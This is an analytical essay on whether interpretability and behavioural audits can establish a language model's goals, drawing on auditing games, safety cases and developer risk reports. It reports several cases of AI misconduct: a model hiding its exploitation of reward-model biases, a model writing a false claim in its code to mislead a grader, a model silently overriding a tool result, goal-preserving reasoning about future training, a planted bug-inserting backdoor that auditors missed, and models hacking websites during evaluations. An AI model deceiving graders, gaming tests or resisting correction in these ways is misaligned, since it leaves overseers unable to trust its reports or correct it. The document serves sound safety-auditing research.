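Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried their method on the model from Marks and colleagues' game, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers in training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

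Anthropic's summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditing agents using the method, but without access to the training data, found the model's hidden motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of runs. Agents without the method succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other white-box tools. The results come only from Anthropic, which developed the method, treats the results with caution and calls the auditing game a toy model of misalignment.

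The verbalizer had an advantage because it started as a copy of the audited model and so had already learned from the documents about the Oxford study. The result also depended on which layer it read. The researchers chose one just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Verbalizers trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose.

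An agent won the game if its report established that the model knew its odd habits to be documented biases of reward models. That finding concerns what the model knows, and it fits two explanations of the model's behaviour. The model might add chocolate to a recipe because it expects a reward model to approve, or it might do so out of habit and recognise the habit from the study. The five biases that the researchers left out of the later training can test which explanation is right. A model trying to please reward models should act on those five too, whereas a model with 47 separate habits should not.

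Even that test would not rule out every rival objective. "Do whatever reward models score highly" and "do whatever the Oxford study lists" lead to the same behaviour for all 52 biases. An auditor could try to separate them by telling the model that newer reward models give recipes lower scores for including chocolate.

### Motives in models close to release

Anthropic has also used the method to audit new models before release, and some of the findings concern the models' motives. In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked an arithmetic question whose answer was 491 and told the model to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 as the result and didn't mention the conflict.

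This could be deception, or the model could have relied on its own arithmetic. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned deception only where the model gave the answer, not in the words before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces the features that influence an answer, showed that the model had computed 491 while reading the question and had relied on that more than on the tool. This explains where the number came from, but the conclusion about motive still depends on when a few words appeared in the descriptions.

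In another case, the researchers told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without using macros (small programs that automate steps). It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. Its written output didn't discuss this. The descriptions referred to a grader and presented the added line as a way to mislead it. That is a more specific claim about motive, but it doesn't show whether the model wanted a high score or to look obedient to anyone who might check.

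The most systematic results are about whether a model believes it is being tested, which affects how much auditors can learn from its good behaviour. Anthropic reports signs of this belief in the descriptions for 26 per cent of problems on a popular coding benchmark and less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Since nobody can observe the belief directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect it. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test moved the measure in the expected direction, and rewriting the tests to seem more realistic tended to lower it. Auditors could check a reading of a model's goal in the same way.

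Behaviour still strongly influences overall judgements of risk. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Protecting what the developers want

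A model may also reason about its own goals and how to keep them. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) examines the written reasoning of the language model GLM-5.3 in routine tests at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The model occasionally considered, without prompting, how its actions might affect future training. For example, it reasoned that if it did something misaligned now, training might reinforce the action and make similar ones more likely.

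The model appeared to think it was protecting the goals its developers intended. Højmark and Newman warn that similar reasoning could preserve misaligned goals. Their best guess is that the model's reasoning developed from a habit of working out how training tasks are scored.

This evidence comes from what the model wrote, not from its internals, but it raises the same problem of rival objectives. A model that protects what its developers want will act the same as one that protects what it believes they want, unless that belief is wrong. OpenAI gives the example of a model in a test where it ought to refuse dangerous instructions. The model may realise that the test is about alignment but conclude that the rewarded behaviour is always to follow instructions. If it then protected this behaviour from further training, it would be preserving obedience to dangerous instructions, and its reasoning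 might still refer to its developers' wishes.

A verbalizer could return the same sentence about preserving the developers' values whether the model wants what the developers want or only wants to satisfy its own belief about their wishes. In both cases, the sentence could accurately describe how the model represents its situation. A more informative test would give the model a chance to find out that its belief is wrong. Only a model that wants what the developers want has a reason to ask them and accept a correction.

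### What a planted label leaves out

Matching a planted description measures coarse identification, meaning whether the auditor has found roughly the right behaviour. It is a useful thing to measure, since auditors often fail at it. But several objectives can fit the same short description. The rivals below would look much like four of AuditBench's behaviours in most conversations:

| Planted behaviour | A possible rival | A case that would separate them |
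|---|---|---|
| Gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers | Praises whoever controls its training | An outside contractor who is about to retrain the model |
| Favours Russia's interests in policy discussions | Opposes whatever the United States favours | A policy that benefits both countries |
| Tries to make users emotionally attached to it | Tries to keep conversations going | A user who would talk for longer about something impersonal |
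| Cares about animals and withholds information that might be used to harm them | Avoids any part in harming animals | An animal that will suffer more if the user doesn't get the information |

If the planted description doesn't distinguish between two objectives, the grader can't justify penalizing an auditor for confusing them. Auditors sometimes draw finer distinctions on their own. In the audit of a model that praised Anthropic's researchers, the agent checked how the model treated people from other AI labs, which ruled out a general liking for AI researchers. But the agent could have succeeded without considering who controls the model's training.

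The description used as the answer key may also be wrong about what the model learned, just as the CoinRun agents didn't learn the goal their engineers intended. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that their models showed the planted behaviours in scenarios written to bring them out, but a close rival objective might produce the same behaviours there. If a model had learned the rival objective, an auditor who reported it correctly could lose marks.

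A benchmark could test whether auditors can distinguish rival objectives by planting them in pairs of models. Researchers could train one model to praise people from Anthropic and another to praise whoever controls its training, using examples in which the two objectives call for different behavior. They would then give an auditor the internals of both models, but only conversations in which the two behave alike, and ask which model is which. Guessing would be right half the time, so an auditor who did reliably better would have to be learning the difference from the internals.

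## What an audit can establish about a model's goals

An auditor who could tell two planted rivals apart would still face a harder job with a commercial model, because nobody could supply the list of candidates. A sceptic can turn this into a general argument:

1. Auditors find an internal structure that helps select the model's actions.
2. That structure, together with everything the model did in tests, fits several objectives.
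3. Some of those objectives call for different actions in deployment, when people put the model to use.
4. So the audit can't certify which objective the model has.

The sceptic's argument assumes that auditors have found a structure the model uses, though often they haven't. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps in working out how a network functions: splitting it into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. A structure that auditors found with a probe may fail the testing step because it has no influence on the model's actions. That failure doesn't answer the sceptic, since auditors who have the wrong structure know even less about the goal.

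Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, explains formally why an audit that uses only behaviour can leave several objectives consistent with the evidence. The proof assumes that auditors see a finite set of interactions, that the model can respond to cues that it is being tested, and that two hypotheses about its alignment predict the same actions in every test but different actions elsewhere. Both hypotheses then give every possible test record the same probability, so no way of scoring the record can distinguish them. The result depends mostly on the last assumption. To show that it can hold, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model, which then complied perfectly when prompts openly signalled an evaluation, but not when they signalled it implicitly. The experiment shows that such a model can be built, but does not measure how often ordinary training produces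 one.

Access to internals weakens the premise that several objectives fit. If auditors know how a network will respond to some input, they can reject any account of its goals and beliefs that predicts a different response. For the cell-number robot, they can do this for all 25 combinations of cell and charger position by tracing a single weight. With large models, several objectives still fit because auditors understand only part of the network. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects results on how hard it is to work out the rest. Checking even simple properties of a common kind of network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. No general procedure can decide whether a system that can run any program meets an alignment requirement on every input. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst cases, and a particular network may be much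 easier to check.

The objectives also have to lead to different actions in deployment. They won't if the robot works only in corridors where the charger is beside the east wall, or if it can't distinguish those corridors from others. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit from this. Let I be the information, in nats, that a model's observations carry about whether it is in a test or in use, when the two are equally likely. The probability of any action can then differ between tests and use by at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. If the model can always distinguish tests from use, I is about 0.69 and the limit is above 1, so it doesn't restrict how much the model's behavior can differ.

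Tests that closely resemble real use therefore give some protection, but only on average. If the charger has moved in 1 per cent of real corridors, the robot could go the wrong way in every one of those corridors with little change in its overall behaviour.

The sceptic's conclusion follows if "certify" means singling out one objective and excluding every other. Even then, some of the objectives an audit can't rule out may be more likely than others, and an auditor may not need to know which one is right.

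### Objections and replies

Auditors can respond by running the network on new inputs, which works well for the charger and the wall. If they draw 300 corridors at random from those where the robot will work, and the robot reaches the charger in all of them, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in less than about 1 per cent of such corridors, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, apply the same kind of reasoning to alignment. They represent what people want as a collection of specific requirements and work out how far independent evaluation can show that a system meets them. How to choose requirements that capture people's intentions, and when success will extend to requirements outside the collection, remain open problems. The sceptic's rival objectives differ in exactly those places. Testing can also miss rare failures.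 A robot that fails once in 10,000 runs will probably pass all 300 tests, but will fail about 100 times in a million runs.

The sceptical argument, applied to people, seems to show that nobody knows what anyone else wants. A colleague who has been honest for twenty years might be honest only until the stakes are high enough. The sceptic can accept this, because nobody certifies colleagues' goals either. But we have good reasons to think some rival goals are unlikely in other people, since they are built much as we are and we have seen how many of them behave when the stakes rise. Auditors know far less about which rival goals training tends to produce in models. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the people holding them, a cue that few people would have guessed. Copies of a model also share its flaws, so one odd exception in its goals could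 affect thousands of workplaces at once. The comparison with people still shows that certainty is too high a standard for an audit.

Another objection is that only coarse goals matter for safety. A building manager who wants to know whether the robot will hurt anybody may not care whether it is seeking a charger or a wall. This is often right, and it is the idea behind ambiguity tolerance, which allows an audit to leave several candidate goals open if they all imply the same answer to the question at hand. But auditors have to check that the candidates do agree, because a reassuring label isn't enough to show it.

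*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that ordinary objectives can create an incentive to resist human override. If somebody stops the robot in cell 3, it reaches neither the charger nor the wall. Under either objective, it would have a reason to stay away from the person with the stop button, if it could represent what the button does and had some way to avoid it. An auditor could determine whether the goal is the charger or the wall without learning anything about whether the robot would resist being stopped. A better test would be to press the button and watch what the robot does the next time that person approaches.

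The system may also have no unified goal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that goals are hard to study because nobody can inspect them directly and systems' behaviour is only sometimes consistent with coherent principles. The maze-running mouse, for example, went for the cheese or the corner depending on the layout.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, distinguishes coherent misalignment from context-dependent misalignment. A coherently misaligned model acts broadly like a single agent with bad aims. A model with context-dependent misalignment is more like a collection of agents that different situations bring out, at least one of which is misaligned. Anthropic treats these as two ends of a scale. As a rough measure, it suggests the share of possible inputs that lead to misaligned computations,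 as judged by someone with perfect interpretability tools, but adds that even this person might find some cases hard to judge.

If a model is like this, the auditor has no single goal to certify, but still needs to know what the model will do and when. Even if the model misbehaves on only a small share of inputs, the risk may not be small. The newsletter writer thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a model might misbehave when it is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it could gain a lot by doing so. The share also depends on how the auditor counts inputs, since a situation that makes up a tiny share of all possible inputs may be common in use.

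Auditors can test how stable a tendency is. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) proposes disturbing a system for some time, then stopping and checking whether it returns to its earlier behaviour in similar situations without a reminder of the original prompt or reward. The test includes a control system that behaves the same way in evaluations for a different reason, such as following a prompt instead of having learned the behaviour in training. If only the trained system recovers, auditors have some evidence of a lasting disposition. They would still need to judge whether the disposition is good, because bad ones can be just as stable.

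### A class of objectives and a range of situations

An audit can support the more limited claim that, within a specified range of situations, a model's objective belongs to a specified class of objectives, all of which are acceptable for the decision at hand.

Let C be the class of objectives and S the range of situations. The auditor has to show that the model's objective is in C, and that a model with any objective in C would act acceptably in every situation in S. The auditor also needs some evidence about the model's beliefs and competence, since a model with an acceptable objective can still do harm by mistake. Sometimes the auditor only needs to rule out one dangerous action, as with weak predictability. If the model has no unified goal, C can contain patterns of behaviour instead of objectives.

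If the audit's claim covers only a building where the charger is always beside the east wall, the class C of possible goals can include both "charger" and "wall". If it also covers buildings where people move the charger, the auditor has to exclude "wall". Covering a wider range of buildings makes the claim more useful but harder to support. A larger class is easier to defend, because the auditor has fewer rival goals to rule out, but it is more likely to contain an unacceptable one.

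The auditor should also define "acceptable" before seeing the results. Großmann warns that if people infer a system's intended behaviour from outcomes, they can call almost any harm "unintended", and misalignment becomes impossible to test for. Similarly, an auditor who sets the standard afterwards could count any result as a success.

Claims of this sort fit into a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) says such cases should describe the decision, the reasons for framing it that way, the system in its surroundings and the justification for calling it safe. The paper borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a felicitous falsehood, a simplification that isn't strictly true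 but helps people understand. The safety case has to show that each simplification is "true enough" for the decision. For example, "the robot wants the charger" could be true enough for deciding whether to use the robot in one building, but dangerously false in another.

Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an invented company, RobotCorp, that is deciding whether an AI agent may write code for robots that work alongside people. The decision-maker also has to list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. While working through the case, the researchers changed the decision and the system as well as the argument. An audit could lead to similar changes. For example, if nobody can rule out an unacceptable objective, the company can restrict where it uses the system. Barrett and colleagues also devised tests of whether decision-makers understand a case, but have not yet tried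 them.

### Auditing the corridor robot

An auditor has to decide whether the robot may work in buildings where the charger could be in any cell. The auditor knows only that the charger was in cell 5 throughout training, and considers "charger" and "wall" equally likely to be the robot's goal.

The auditor moves the charger to cell 1 and starts the robot in cell 3. A charger-seeker should go west, but it might misread a sensor or make a random move, so the auditor expects it to go west 95 per cent of the time. A wall-seeker should go west only 5 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by the ratio of these probabilities:

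odds after the run = odds before × (0.95 / 0.05) = 1 × 19.

One westward run therefore gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of "charger", a probability of 95 per cent. A second raises the odds to 361 to 1, if the errors in the two runs are independent. They won't be if a broken sensor misleads the robot in the same way every time. The auditor could guard against this by changing the starting cell and the charger's position between runs.

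Now add a rival, "charger, except in buildings with lifts", under which the robot seeks the wall if the building has a lift. Suppose the auditor gives this rival a tenth of the probability that previously belonged to "charger". In buildings without lifts, it predicts the same moves as the plain charger objective, so the probabilities change as follows:

| Westward runs in buildings without lifts | Charger | Charger, except with lifts | Wall |
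|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| One | 85.5% | 9.5% | 5% |
| Two | 89.8% | 10.0% | 0.3% |
| A thousand | 90% | 10% | Almost 0 |

Each westward run is evidence against the wall objective and for both charger objectives, so the lift rival becomes more likely as the tests go on. The odds between the two charger objectives stay at 9 to 1. The 95 per cent that the auditor calculated after one run was their combined probability, whether or not the auditor had thought of lifts.

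If the auditor put the charger in cell 1 of a building with a lift, a single run in which the robot went west would raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 171 to 1. But someone has to think of testing lifts first, and countless other exceptions are possible, such as buildings with escalators or blue carpets. If the auditor can't test them all, the final probability depends on how likely training was to produce exceptions. Training many similar robots and testing them in varied buildings would help to estimate that. Even without that estimate, the auditor can support a claim about buildings without lifts that resemble the tested ones.

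### What internals add

Examining a model's internals can show which inputs drive the goal variable, here the robot's value unit. If no signal about lifts can reach the unit, or reach the wheels by another route, the rival objective involving lifts is impossible and the auditor doesn't need to visit a building with a lift. If the robot has a camera, the auditor has to trace what the network takes from the image, including things that often accompany lifts, such as metal doors.

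The auditor could be wrong about this, and the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a tracing method returns "no input from lifts" for 99 per cent of robots without a lift exception and for 10 per cent of robots with one. This result multiplies the odds that a robot has no exception by 0.99 / 0.10, or 9.9, and raises them from 9 to 1 to about 89 to 1. If the method misses half of the exceptions, the odds rise only to about 18 to 1. Researchers can measure the miss rate on robots in which they have planted exceptions. For language models, a miss rate of 10 per cent seems too low, given how often auditors have failed to find planted behaviours.

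Two results would count against the auditor's account of the inputs. The value unit's output might change when somebody changes something that supposedly has no effect on it, such as the floor number. Or the robot's moves might change while the auditor holds the unit's output fixed, which would mean something else was also steering the robot.

Internals can also reveal conditions that no test has triggered. The auditor might find a unit that stayed at zero in every run, and so had no effect on behaviour, but whose weights would reverse the robot's preferences if it switched on. The auditor can switch the unit on by hand, but must then find out whether any real input does the same. If a thorough search finds none, the unit may be a harmless leftover from training.

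Anthropic has reported an audit that missed something similar. Its researchers trained a model to start adding bugs to code only after several separate sessions with the same external memory file. The auditors never created those conditions and didn't detect the behaviour. They had succeeded in three earlier exercises, though only one of those involved a trait that researchers had worked hard to conceal. A separate system that monitors the model's work did detect the bugs.

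Anthropic says the result is consistent with its view that audits may miss rare behaviours. It adds that its staff don't currently use models in the way that triggers the bugs, so a real model with this flaw would do no harm through it until somebody introduced a new tool or set-up. The audit's conclusion might therefore still hold for current uses, but a change that looks minor to an engineer could put the model in conditions the auditors didn't cover.

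Even when a model's internals don't settle what its goal is, they can suggest which tests to run. If a unit responds to metal doors, the auditor might test the robot near a lift. If the value unit is linked to the camera's green channel, the auditor might move the charger's light. The auditor should be able to show that these tests reveal more failures than the same number of randomly chosen tests. If they don't, the internal evidence isn't helping the auditor choose tests, and relying on it may cause the auditor to miss better ones.

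Anthropic also repeated some of its tests of Mythos Preview while suppressing the internal representations associated with the model's awareness of being evaluated. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, but its levels of deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This makes it less likely that the model was behaving well only because it recognised the tests. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that the technique would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only in realistic situations, and it didn't use the technique in its most realistic tests.

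### How research agendas and safety cases word the claim

*Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) makes one of the boldest claims for internal evidence. It describes interpretability as a way to "understand, verify, and intervene on model reasoning", and says that without it alignment "becomes a matter of hope". "Verify" here covers two tasks of different sizes. An auditor can verify that the value unit follows the charger in the corridors tested, but verifying that the robot will seek the charger everywhere is a much larger task. The paper does recommend combining interpretability with behavioural methods, and it proposes pilot audits of medium-sized open models, which would help show how much auditors can verify.

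Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs would answer the sceptic, but practical goals are often much easier to achieve. Researchers could redirect the mouse in the maze by editing one activation, although they couldn't predict everything it would do. People who say they understand a model's goal should specify which kind of understanding they mean.

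*The Singapore Consensus* makes a more careful claim, that interpretability could help in building safety cases if it is "thorough enough". The condition is sensible, but it comes with no measure of thoroughness. Auditors could use the rate at which they miss planted exceptions. Without such a measure, they risk false confidence from incorrect or incomplete interpretations, a risk that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes.

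Some safety cases don't depend on knowing a model's goals. Google DeepMind has argued that a model was safe from scheming, or secretly pursuing aims its developers don't share, because it lacked the necessary abilities. Barrett and colleagues used this case as a component of their RobotCorp example. Arguments from inability get weaker as models become more capable.

Anthropic's reports include claims about dangerous goals as a class. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) expressed moderate confidence that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. That leaves open what goals the model has, and even whether it has any. Anthropic's 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 listed "exploratory" interpretability work among the reasons for thinking that the model couldn't undermine the assessment. In that report, internal evidence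 helps to show that the auditors can trust their other evidence.

The update on Mythos Preview comes closest to a claim about a named class of dangers and range of uses. It defines danger by six pathways, such as planting weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of later models, and covers Anthropic's own use of the model. The assessment found no coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic says this could mean that the model has no unknown dangerous tendencies, that it has some but hid them, or that the tests didn't bring them out. Anthropic has moderate confidence in the first explanation.

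Little of that confidence comes from reading the model's goals. Anthropic calls its white-box work on recent models "limited", though reassuring. It thinks hidden tendencies are unlikely mainly because Mythos Preview did poorly when researchers asked it to keep secrets or carry out hidden tasks. The tests may also have failed to bring out a tendency, which is closer to the lift rival. Here Anthropic relies on data from its staff's real use of the model, and it names new ways of using the model as the main remaining risk. This describes the range honestly, but a list of the tools and memory set-ups the auditors covered would help engineers tell when a change requires a new audit.

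Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as quoted by thezvi, defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a particular context, whether or not anyone can observe it. A computation is misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person with full understanding would find the computation unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. That understanding might require interpretability tools that don't yet exist. The definition has the advantage of not assuming that a model has one overall goal, and it depends on whether a computation is acceptable rather than which objective it serves. But current auditors can't apply it directly, so they have to infer whether a computation is misaligned from behaviour, written reasoning and partial readings of internals.

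That inference again depends on models being bad at hiding things. According to thezvi, the report acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if models had strong covert abilities. thezvi also doubts that Anthropic would notice the warning signs it expects to see. During evaluations, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic didn't notice until a review prompted by events at OpenAI. A developer that doesn't know what its models can reach can't tell whether they are still within the range of situations its auditors assessed.
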